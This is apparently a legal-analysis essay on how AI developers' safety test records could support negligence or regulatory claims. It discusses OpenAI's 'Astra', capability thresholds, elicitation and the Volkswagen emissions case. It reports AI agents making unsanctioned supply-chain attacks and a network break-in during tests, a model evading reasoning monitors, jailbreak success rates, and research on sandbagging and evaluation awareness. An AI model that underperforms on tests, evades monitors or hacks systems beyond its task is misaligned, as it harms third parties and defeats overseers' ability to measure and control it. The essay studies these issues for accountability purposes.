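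The trial weakens the claimant's inference but doesn't disprove it. The participants used models from the middle of 2025, which were much less capable than Astra. Very few people in either group finished, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies may change its High finding.

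The objection is weaker in cybersecurity, because testers can let a model attack real software in an isolated environment. Irregular tested Astra on current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws, so the model had to do much of what a real attacker does. A claimant can rely on these results without arguing that a quiz predicts practical ability, although the model may still fail against better-defended targets.

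### The tested configuration resembles the one in use

On 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software or services that the victims rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity, so OpenAI could answer that the figures describe a product it doesn't sell. Some of OpenAI's own published results for Astra have the same limitation, as OpenAI notes that they reflect the wider access it gives to approved defenders, not the default version.

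The claimant's best reply is that a developer also uses its models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than its customers get. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the agents responsible were running without at least some of those safeguards. For a company in Hugging Face's position, the relevant configuration is the one OpenAI used in the test that led to the break-in, not the safer one its customers had.

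AISI's own testing in July had the same problem. The institute had disabled the classifiers to measure underlying capability and given the agents live internet access. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. According to OpenAI, the institute hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports the institute's statement that its test conditions don't reflect how companies release models to the public. That is a good defense against a claim about the public product but not much help against a claim by someone whose systems the agents reached.

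Besides safeguards, other parts of the test configuration affect the result. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned problem. Without intervention from the cyber safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, the order of the two models was reversed. A lawyer can't apply either rate to a real deployment without showing that the deployment resembled that test. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended its system card to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

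AISI's record is enough to prove the narrower claim that Astra can complete such an attack in a simulation and sometimes does so without being asked.

### The capability creates a real risk

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's threshold, however, describes a capability. The risk also depends on who can reach that capability, what they want to do with it and how well the safeguards work. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the Critical finding comes first in a list that also describes refusals, monitoring and tighter internal security, and a developer would insist that a court read the whole list.

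OpenAI also tested its models' safeguards. On its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can keep trying. If ten prompts each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring in addition to the model's own refusals. A court would need evidence of how those layers perform together against a persistent attacker, which a single refusal rate doesn't show. OpenAI also concedes that Astra can sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning, at least when testers instruct it to.

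The developer may also argue that the people likely to misuse the model gain little from it. A government's hackers may already be able to do what the model does, and an amateur may be unable to use its answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw a response receive full marks for the first time on a test of evading biosecurity screening. Its experts then raised concerns about the method's efficiency and reliability, leaving its practical value uncertain.

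A claimant therefore needs evidence about attackers as well as models, such as usage logs, reports of earlier misuse and testimony from security specialists. The developer can't defeat the claim just by blaming the attacker. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that courts have sometimes treated hijacking as a reasonably foreseeable means of attack. He thinks the developer has a stronger argument if someone else retrained the model and substantially changed its behavior.

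### The developer knew, or should have known

Dated records are very good evidence of what a developer knew and when. OpenAI issued its "cannot rule out" statement on 7 August and its Critical finding on 1 September. On 18 August, between the two, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which refers to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

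Suppose an internal run of Astra had damaged someone's network on 20 August. The owner could use both August statements to prove that OpenAI knew such damage was possible, but not the September one. She could still use the September tests to prove that Astra had the capability, if the model hadn't changed much in between. AISI published its simulation results more than three weeks after Astra's release, so they don't show what OpenAI knew on release day unless the institute had already shared them with the company.

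A developer might still claim that it couldn't have foreseen what an autonomous model would do. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that a system's autonomy can shield the people behind it by obscuring the foreseeability and intent that legal doctrines depend on. The paper proposes that courts examine the system's design for evidence of human fault, treating its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Existing negligence law may already be enough to answer the developer's claim. Choi points out that the precise manner of an injury doesn't matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature, and he is unpersuaded that a model's own behavior breaks the chain of responsibility. On that view, a developer that had seen its agents break out of a test would struggle to call the next breakout unforeseeable just because the agents exploited a different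 flaw.

The claimant can also succeed by proving what the developer should have known. Choi compares the developer with a reasonably prudent AI modeler, who is familiar with commonly used techniques but doesn't have to adopt cutting-edge research. The claimant can use a record to show which tests the developer ran. To prove that a careful developer would have run others, the claimant needs an expert or evidence of what competitors were doing.

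### A reasonable precaution was available

Records usually describe the precautions a developer took, so a claimant has to look elsewhere for the ones it could have taken, and the developer's own conduct is often the best place to start. A claimant might argue that if OpenAI could isolate its tests and monitor every run of Astra in August, it could have done so in July. OpenAI could answer that some of these controls took time to build, or that nobody understood the need for them until the Hugging Face incident. A judge or jury would have to decide whose argument was more convincing for each control, because cutting off a test's internet access is much simpler than building a new monitoring system.

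Precautions also burden other people. OpenAI warned that its new safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Axios reported that a flagged task would stop outright for customers using the model through the API. A court deciding whether the company should have used stricter settings would need to consider both how many attacks they would have blocked and how much legitimate work they would have disrupted.

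Competitors' practices help show what was feasible, but, as in the tugboat case, they don't settle what was reasonable. Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers by customary care, as they judge doctors, because the field has so little agreement on methods. A developer that followed a recognized minority approach would then have met its duty, even if most experts disapproved. The choice of standard could decide a case about test records. If companies follow several testing practices, it is hard to prove that a developer departed from custom, but under a reasonableness standard a jury could still find that none of those practices was careful enough.

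| Premise | What the record can prove | What else the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures the capability | Success on particular tasks, and how the testers scored them | Evidence that the tasks resemble the real activity |
| The configuration resembles the one in use | The model version, tools and safeguards in the test | Deployment settings and internal-use logs |
| The capability creates a real risk | How the safeguards performed in tests | Evidence about attackers, access and actual misuse |
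| The developer knew or should have known | What its staff saw and wrote, and when | Expert evidence, if the claim is that it should have looked harder |
| A reasonable precaution was available | Measures the developer considered, adopted or rejected | Feasibility, cost and other developers' practices |

A regulator may be able to skip some of these steps. If a developer broke a specific promise in its safety framework, California could seek a penalty under SB 53 without showing that anyone was likely to misuse the model or that the cost of the promised safeguards was reasonable.

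### Why a success proves more than a failure

If testers verify that a model took over a computer, they know it can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, they know only that those prompts, tools and attempts weren't enough. The strength of a rule-out result, which is offered to show that a model lacks a capability, therefore depends heavily on how likely the test was to detect that capability.

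As an invented example, suppose that 5% of comparable models have a dangerous capability. A test detects it in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the capability, and the test detects 40 of them. It also gives false alarms for 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 positive results, 40 are correct, so a positive result raises the probability that a model has the capability from 5% to about 30%. A negative result lowers it to about 1.2%.

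If weak elicitation, perhaps due to a small computing budget, reduces the detection rate to 30%, the test misses 35 of the 50 capable models. A model that tests negative then has about a 3.9% chance of being capable.

| Result | Models with the capability | All models with this result | Probability of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 80% detection | 40 | 135 | 30% |
| Negative, 80% detection | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
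| Negative, 30% detection | 35 | 890 | 3.9% |

A developer could truthfully report "no evidence of the capability" in either of the last two rows, even though it would have learned very little from the weak test.

A 30% probability doesn't satisfy the civil standard of proof, so a claimant with only this positive result couldn't prove that the model had the capability. She might still prove carelessness, because careful people often take precautions against things that probably won't happen. If she is suing over an injury, she will need further evidence that the model could do what she says it did.

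A positive result is much stronger evidence when false alarms are rare. If testers confirm that the model took over the target using the intended flaw, the false-alarm rate might be closer to 0.1%. The same 1,000 models would then produce about 40 correct positives and one false one, so a model that tested positive would be about 98% likely to have the capability. Multiple-choice biology tests can't be checked this way, so a high score may accurately record the model's answers and still be a false alarm about what the model could help someone do in a laboratory.

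The starting figure of 5% also matters, and nobody has a reliable way to choose it. If the model's predecessor had nearly crossed the threshold, 50% might be more reasonable. A negative result from the strong test would then leave an 18% chance that the model has the capability, and one from the weak test would leave 44%. A developer that had recently seen its models' scores climb steeply would have trouble justifying much confidence in a single negative result.

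Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its higher threshold for help with new ones. A claimant could use the CB-1 finding to show that Anthropic knew the model needed safeguards against helping with known weapons. Anthropic could cite the CB-2 finding to explain why it hadn't added safeguards for new weapons, and the claimant would then have to challenge the tests behind that finding or show that Anthropic had reason to doubt them.

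What a test result proves can depend heavily on where the threshold is set, as OpenAI's biology tests for Astra show. Four tests inform OpenAI's decision about the Critical level in biology, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In one, the model predicts how well altered versions of a harmless virus will package their genetic material. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls that threshold preliminary and admits that setting thresholds for the three newer tests is difficult. A court would probably accept that Astra scored below the threshold. It would be much harder to establish that a model just above the threshold is dangerous, or that one just below it is safe.

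Some low scores may not measure ability. On a test that OpenAI is retiring, the model sees five candidate proteins and has to find the ones that bind to a target. Only one does, but the model isn't told this. Astra scored 0.0% and its predecessor 7.6%. Picking one protein at random should give the right answer about a fifth of the time, so Astra's zero more likely reflects how it approached the task than how little biology it knows. A developer that offered this score as proof of inability would be open to damaging cross-examination.

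Buhl and colleagues describe a more careful way to use rule-out results. Their "inability argument" is that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. In their sketch, the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and writes a new safety case once that margin runs out. A negative result would then have an expiry date and a list of assumptions. If the developer kept relying on the result after the margin ran out, a claimant could use the developer's own safety case to show that the developer should have tested again.

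### Weighing the risk against the precaution

American judges sometimes explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L.

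To use these probabilities in the test above, a court would first have to convert the probability of a capability into a probability of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a capable model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss that a certain precaution would prevent. After a positive result, the expected loss is 30% × 1% × $1 billion, or about $3 million. After a negative result, it is about $120,000 with the strong test and $390,000 with the weak one.

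A precaution costing $1 million would therefore be worth taking only after the positive result. If it cost $250,000, the developer should take it after the weak test but could reasonably skip it after the strong one. If the developer argued that it didn't know its test was weak, the claimant would have to prove that it should have known, because the formula uses the risk as a careful person would have seen it at the time of the decision.

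The calculation is less exact than it looks, because nobody can confidently say that the chance of harm is 1% rather than 0.01%, and each side's experts will choose figures that suit their client. The problem is worse when the possible loss is catastrophic. If the loss were $1 trillion, the calculation would justify spending more than $100 million even after a negative result from the strong test. A claimant who may assume any loss can justify almost any precaution, including never releasing the model.

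The burden of a precaution includes the developer's expenses, the bugs that defenders would have fixed with the model's help, and the work that customers lose to mistaken warnings. The last two mostly affect people who aren't in court. The formula also applies to one precaution at a time, but a developer has to choose among many that overlap. If classifiers already stop most attacks, adding a monitor can prevent only the losses from attacks that get past them.

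Judges rarely ask juries to apply the formula. They usually tell jurors to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula is most useful for checking an expert's argument, because applying it requires the expert to state how likely the harm was and how much the precaution would have reduced it.

### Whether a cautious label is an admission

When OpenAI announced that it couldn't "rule out" the Critical level for Astra, it was describing its own uncertainty, and the statement would have been true whether the company thought the chance was 10% or 60%. The announcement is strong evidence that OpenAI knew about the possibility, but weak evidence that Astra had the capability. OpenAI's High label in biology is also partly precautionary because it rests in part on refusal-adjusted scores, which the company calls a conservative upper bound on performance.

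A sensible developer will sometimes apply a label that turns out to be wrong. In the earlier example, a developer that treated every positive result as a reason to add safeguards would be wrong about 95 of the 135 models it labeled, though the safeguards could still be worth adding. A court that treated each label as an admission that the model was dangerous would therefore be wrong about most of those models.

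The wording can become an admission as the evidence grows. By September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold, so its lawyers would struggle to argue later that the model lacked the capability without explaining what the company's own experts got wrong. They could point out that Irregular recorded no success against fully hardened targets, but OpenAI knew that when it applied the label. They would do better to accept the capability and defend the safeguards.

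A label also helps show that the developer was careful, as long as the developer acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The company's pauses in August are stronger evidence of care than the announcement, because anyone can announce concern. The logs should show which activities stopped, whether any continued without approval, and when the new controls were working.

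If the framework requires safeguards once a model may have reached a capability level, the state may need only the label to prove that the promise applied. It could then seek a penalty for missing safeguards even if later tests showed that the model had never reached that level. Those tests would help the developer much more in a negligence case, because an injured person would still have to show that the model could do the harm she blames on it.

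## Claims that a developer tested too weakly to find a capability

Under-elicitation means making too little effort to draw out a model's abilities during testing, so that it scores below what it can do. A developer that misses a dangerous capability this way may release the model with too few safeguards, and its files will contain a reassuring score instead of a warning. To prove breach, the claimant has to show that the score understated the model's capability and that a careful developer would have measured it more accurately.

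A low score can have four different causes, and the developer's fault varies a great deal between them.

| Cause | Example | Developer's fault | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate weak testing | Staff cut the token budget because a longer run might cross the threshold | Serious, and possibly fraud if the company presents the score as a fair one | Messages explaining the cut |
| Careless testing | Nobody notices that the model's command line has stopped working | Negligence, if a careful tester would have noticed | Error messages, skipped checks |
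| Methods of the day | A technique invented a year later doubles the score | Usually none | Dates on which methods became public |
| Sandbagging | The model recognizes the test and answers badly | Depends on whether the developer caused it or should have caught it | Training records, checks for hidden ability |

American courts have dealt with careless and deliberate ignorance in other fields. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must test its product and must do more research the more dangerous the product is. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that stopped a test early to avoid crossing a threshold might fit that description. No court appears to have applied either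 rule to the testing of an AI model, and it remains unsettled whether a model legally counts as a product.

### How test settings change a score

Even the layout of a question can change a model's score. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, cites a 2023 study in which small formatting changes moved some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites an Anthropic post reporting shifts of about five points from changes such as labeling the answers (1) instead of (A). These figures come from older models, so a court can't infer from them how much formatting affects a current one.

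A model that can run code can try an exploit, read the error message and fix the mistake. Without a command line, it has to write the whole exploit correctly on the first attempt. A tester who withholds the command line therefore gives the model a much harder task than an attacker would.

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can teach a model the format of a task or stop it from refusing the task. Refusals can lower a score considerably, as they did on Astra's biology test.

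The effect of retries is easier to calculate. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack each time it tries, a tester who runs it once will probably record a failure. Over ten independent attempts, the model has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, and over fifty, about 92%. A score based on one attempt therefore greatly understates the threat from an attacker who can retry freely, but it may be fairly realistic if a single failed attempt would alert the target.

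A larger computing budget lets the model reason for longer and run more commands. The logs may show that the budget was too small, as in AISI's network simulation, where Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit.

The harness controls what information carries over from one step to the next, which can affect the model's score more than anything else on this list.

### How large the gap can be

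A clear recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests puzzle-solving rather than danger. Its simple two-dimensional games have no instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

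| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the Standard harness to 99.9% in the adapter. Reasoning effort made a big difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. A tester who worked hard on one setting could therefore still greatly underestimate the model's real ability.

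The costs are just as relevant to a court. The most expensive configuration in the table scored only 35.2%, while the best one cost less than half as much. The size of a testing bill alone therefore can't prove that a developer elicited a model well or poorly.

ARC Prize had a good reason to use the weaker Standard harness, which lets it compare different companies' models on equal terms. But the purpose of a danger test is usually to find out what someone could do with the model, and an attacker can use any feature the developer sells.

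OpenAI had already investigated this problem with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff read Sol's attempts after a puzzlingly low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the conversation instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI added that generic harnesses had produced surprisingly low scores before.

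After that post appeared on 29 July 2026, OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't know a harness could hide so much ability. But the post doesn't show that OpenAI's danger tests had the same fault. For Astra's test on a real browser, OpenAI used its Codex harness, which normally has both settings turned on.

Comparisons between models can mislead for the same reason. OpenAI gives the 99.9% figure on Astra's launch page. According to TNW, press reports, including its own, compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. An expert witness who compared two cyber scores in this way would exaggerate how much the newer model had improved.

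Researchers knew about large elicitation gaps well before 2026. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared methods of improving a model by converting each improvement into training compute. Suppose a tool raises a model's score, and matching that score without the tool would take a model trained with five times the compute. The compute-equivalent gain is then five, and testing the original model without the tool is a bit like testing a model trained with a fifth of the compute.

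| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on some factual, math and date questions | Same |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
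| An agent harness with memory and feedback | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 on a math benchmark | 200 times |

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above five. They ran no experiments of their own, so they have limited confidence in each estimate, and a gain on math problems may not carry over to hacking. Multiplying the gains together would also be wrong, because different methods may provide some of the same improvement. Current models often reason step by step by default, so they already include some of the improvement that testers had to add in 2023.

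More recent work has made elicitation easier to check. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, gives the institute's own researchers a checklist: establishing a baseline score, running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures, trying prompting techniques that might help, and reporting both positive and negative results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's capability leaves out the elicitation, it is a claim about a test configuration. It cites findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that changing the elicitation can affect results on some agent tasks much more than changing the model version.

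### When the model sandbags

Sandbagging is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows their true ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. They could then measure the models' full ability with the password and test whether other methods recovered it without the password.

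Fine-tuning often recovered the hidden performance. On tasks that required long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, though a multiple-choice test needed a few hundred. Poor demonstrations worked less well, no matter how many the researchers used. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable if the hidden ability exceeds what the people providing the demonstrations can do. That could easily happen in cybersecurity, where a tester may want to know whether a model can find flaws that no expert has found.

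*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging without knowing in advance which models were doing it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. After up to 160 hours of work, the second team had caught one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest ones.

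The investigators then received up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still got three of the five wrong. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

These results can't provide an error rate for real evaluations, because they come from ten models in two games and all the sandbagging was artificially created. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be harder to elicit capabilities from models that sandbag without being made to. Such models could also be easier to detect if their visible reasoning mentions the sandbagging.

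Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a separate problem. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. A model can recognize a test and still perform as well as it can, so a remark in the transcript that the situation looks artificial doesn't prove that the model deliberately underperformed. But a developer that sees such remarks has a reason to make the test more realistic or check the score another way.

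Whether the developer is at fault depends on how the sandbagging arose and what the developer did about it. Taylor and colleagues describe how a developer could cause it by accident, such as through training that stops the model from openly refusing but leaves it quietly performing badly. Someone could also deliberately train a model to fail tests, which would amount to deliberately weak testing. If nobody caused the sandbagging, the claimant would have to show that a careful developer would have looked for it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the test task to remove possible sandbagging, so a developer that did not do this in 2026 would need to explain why.

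### The European standard for elicitation

The EU's Code of Practice sets a much more specific standard than American negligence law. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimizes the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing, and the tools and harnesses with which people will probably use it.

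Under the Code, evaluators should also get suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the score. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations.

A cyber test using a harness like ARC Prize's Standard one would probably fall short of this standard for Astra, because customers can use the model with features that the harness leaves out. The Code is also stricter than Choi's standard of the reasonably prudent modeler, because it defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. A signatory could therefore do what most of its competitors do and still fall short.

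The requirement to match likely attackers leaves more room for argument. A government's hackers can spend months building a harness, whereas an amateur may only type questions into a chat window. A developer that considers only amateurs can therefore justify much weaker elicitation, and a regulator would have to challenge that choice before challenging the test. The standard also doesn't apply to the lighter tests that developers run periodically during a model's life, although signatories must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market.

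The Code binds only the companies that sign it, but similar wording could become enforceable in California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) adapts the Code into sample language for a developer's own framework, though METR doesn't consider the sample state of the art. If a large developer published a framework containing the Code's elicitation standard and then didn't follow it, California could seek a penalty under SB 53.

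### How a claimant could prove weak testing

An independent tester may get a much higher score than the developer from the same version of the model, such as 70% on hacking tasks when the developer recorded 20%. If both tests were sound, the developer's test missed much of the model's ability, but the developer wasn't necessarily careless. The claimant's case would be strong if the tester had only turned on a command line that the developer sold to every customer, and much weaker if the tester had spent six months inventing a new harness. The claimant would also need to account for any differences in the tasks and scoring, and show that the higher score holds up when someone repeats the test.

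The developer might object that the outsiders taught the model the skill instead of uncovering it. This objection is serious if the outsiders fine-tuned the model heavily, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't always tell teaching from uncovering. It is less convincing if the outsiders trained the model on one example or didn't train it at all.

A claim that the developer departed from its own written plan avoids much of this debate, because the developer chose the standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that promises elicitation to "overcome model refusals, and avoid underestimating model capabilities", using techniques "such as" prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools. A developer with that framework could probably skip fine-tuning, because the framework lists it only as an example. It would have more trouble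 explaining a test in which the model refused half the questions and the testers did not try to overcome the refusals.

Under the same framework, the developer promises this elicitation only if preliminary evaluations can't rule out a dangerous capability, so a weak preliminary test could prevent the stronger one. A claimant would then need to challenge the preliminary test, but the developer promises much less about how it runs that test. The study also criticizes the framework for not explaining whether its elicitation matches what attackers would do.

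Claimants may also compare a developer's effort to elicit commercial abilities with its effort to elicit dangerous ones. For example, when OpenAI doubted a low score on ARC-AGI-3, its staff read transcripts, found the faults in the harness, rebuilt it and measured the effect of the changes. If a developer did this for a puzzle benchmark but accepted an equally surprising zero on a bioweapons test the same week, a jury might conclude that it preferred the low score. OpenAI describes trying several elicitation methods on Astra's cyber tests, so its published record doesn't show that disparity.

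To make the comparison fair, the claimant would need to count similar things, such as staff hours, harness revisions and low scores investigated. The developer could answer that work on its commercial harness also improves its danger tests. That would be a good answer if those tests used the same harness, which the configuration files should show.

Dates in the test record can show that a developer released a model before its tests had finished. For example, a planned three-week test might have stopped after four days, or results might have arrived after the launch. A signatory of the Code would have to explain how it had completed its assessment, and a developer whose framework promised results before release would be open to legal challenge in California. The claimant's case is weaker if the developer had finished its main tests and only an optional test was still running.

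In a negligence case, the claimant must also show that better testing would have prevented the injury. Suppose a developer promised fifty attempts but stopped after ten failures, and the model in fact had a 5% chance of success on each attempt. The other forty attempts would have had about an 87% chance of revealing the capability, which comfortably meets the civil standard of proof on that point. The claimant would still have to prove that the developer would have acted on the result and that its precautions would have worked.

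### What proof of deliberate evasion looked like at Volkswagen

Greenblatt and colleagues compare a developer that hides a model's capabilities from auditors with Volkswagen, which hid the high emissions of its diesel cars. The cars' software detected government emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. It ran the pollution controls properly during a test and weakened them in ordinary driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

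Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the gap by measuring emissions on the road. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars, and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The company admitted that its employees had designed the software to cheat the tests, and that some had destroyed documents to hide it.

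This was unusually strong proof of intent. Investigators had evidence that the same cars behaved differently under two conditions, software with no plausible innocent purpose, false explanations to regulators, and eventually a confession. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer that deliberately trained its model to perform badly whenever it recognized a safety test. Training data, code and staff messages could prove that in much the same way.

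The comparison with Volkswagen's emissions cheating works less well for most claims of weak testing. Volkswagen had to pass a fixed government test with a numerical limit, so it needed hidden software to cheat. An AI developer often designs its own dangerous-capability tests and can get a low score by choosing a weak one. The only suspicious thing in its records might then be a small token budget, which could also result from a tight schedule.

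An independent measurement also proves less about an AI model than about a car. A better harness can make a model far more capable, so a large gap between two scores may come from the second tester's skill, whereas careful measurement doesn't make a car produce 40 times more pollution. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software, so someone had to decide what it would do in a test. But a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so the behavior alone wouldn't prove that the developer cheated.

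The law was also clearer in Volkswagen's case, because the Clean Air Act bans devices that defeat emissions controls. SB 53 has no equivalent for safety tests, so California would have to show that the developer broke its framework or misled the public.

### The developer's defenses

A developer will often argue that its test looks weak only in hindsight. *The Elicitation Game* reports that researchers have repeatedly brought out hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluating AI systems "nascent" and notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities after deployment. A court should therefore be wary of assuming that a capability was easy to find just because someone eventually found it.

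If developers know that people often find more capabilities in a model after its release, a careful developer should allow for that. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin below the capability level currently considered dangerous. Buhl and colleagues' margin for future improvements rests on a similar idea. A developer that treated its test score as the model's maximum capability and left no margin would have to explain why it ignored a problem that researchers had described years earlier.

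The defense that nobody knew of a better method depends on when better methods became public. Tool use, step-by-step prompting, agent harnesses, repeated attempts and fine-tuning appear in Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review, so a developer could hardly call them unknown in 2026. For newer methods, the claimant needs to find the publication date. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, referred testers to guidance by METR and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, among others, on agent reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration. A developer that ran a careless agent test after that date would have more published advice to account for than one that ran the same test in 2023.

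A known elicitation method doesn't always work. UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Two competent teams could therefore get quite different scores from the same model. A court would need to distinguish a reasonable choice that turned out badly from a failure to take a step that almost any competent tester would have taken, such as checking that the tools work.

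Cost is a weaker defense for skipping fine-tuning than for skipping very long runs. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost. For GPT-4, that would be under $500,000, based on their $50 million estimate for its training compute, though that figure excludes staff time. By contrast, some methods in the table multiply the cost of running the model by 80 or 200. A developer could reasonably decline to use every method on every task, but would find it harder to justify skipping a cheap one on the test that decided whether it could release the model.

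Strong elicitation can also create danger. Fine-tuning a model to help with a biological weapon may produce a model that a thief would want, and *The Singapore Consensus* notes that methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities can be sensitive to share. A developer might therefore reasonably test a harmless substitute task, or limit the work to a few people in a secure facility, but the danger would be a poor reason not to test at all.

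A developer can always say, correctly, that it couldn't prove the model's maximum capability, because someone might still find a better prompt. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that the duty to test shouldn't rest on the developer alone, since a third party with a better harness or more compute can exceed the developer's result, and that independent testers therefore need resources too.

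This fully answers a claim that the developer should have found the maximum, but in negligence the claimant only has to show that a careful developer would have tested harder before relying on the result. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* also suggests restricting access as another precaution when a developer can't tell how much others will get out of its model. A developer that admitted its tests were inconclusive and released the model only to vetted customers would be much easier to defend than one that gave everyone access based on the same tests.

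## Claims that a developer ignored warning results

A warning result is a recorded test result that should have led a careful developer to investigate, add safeguards or stop. The claimant can take this result from the developer's own files, and the dispute is then about what staff did in response. A claimant who alleges weak testing must instead show what a better test would have found.

### What counts as a warning

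A score above a capability threshold is the easiest warning to prove, because the developer decided in advance what such a score would mean. Its safety framework usually also sets out the next steps.

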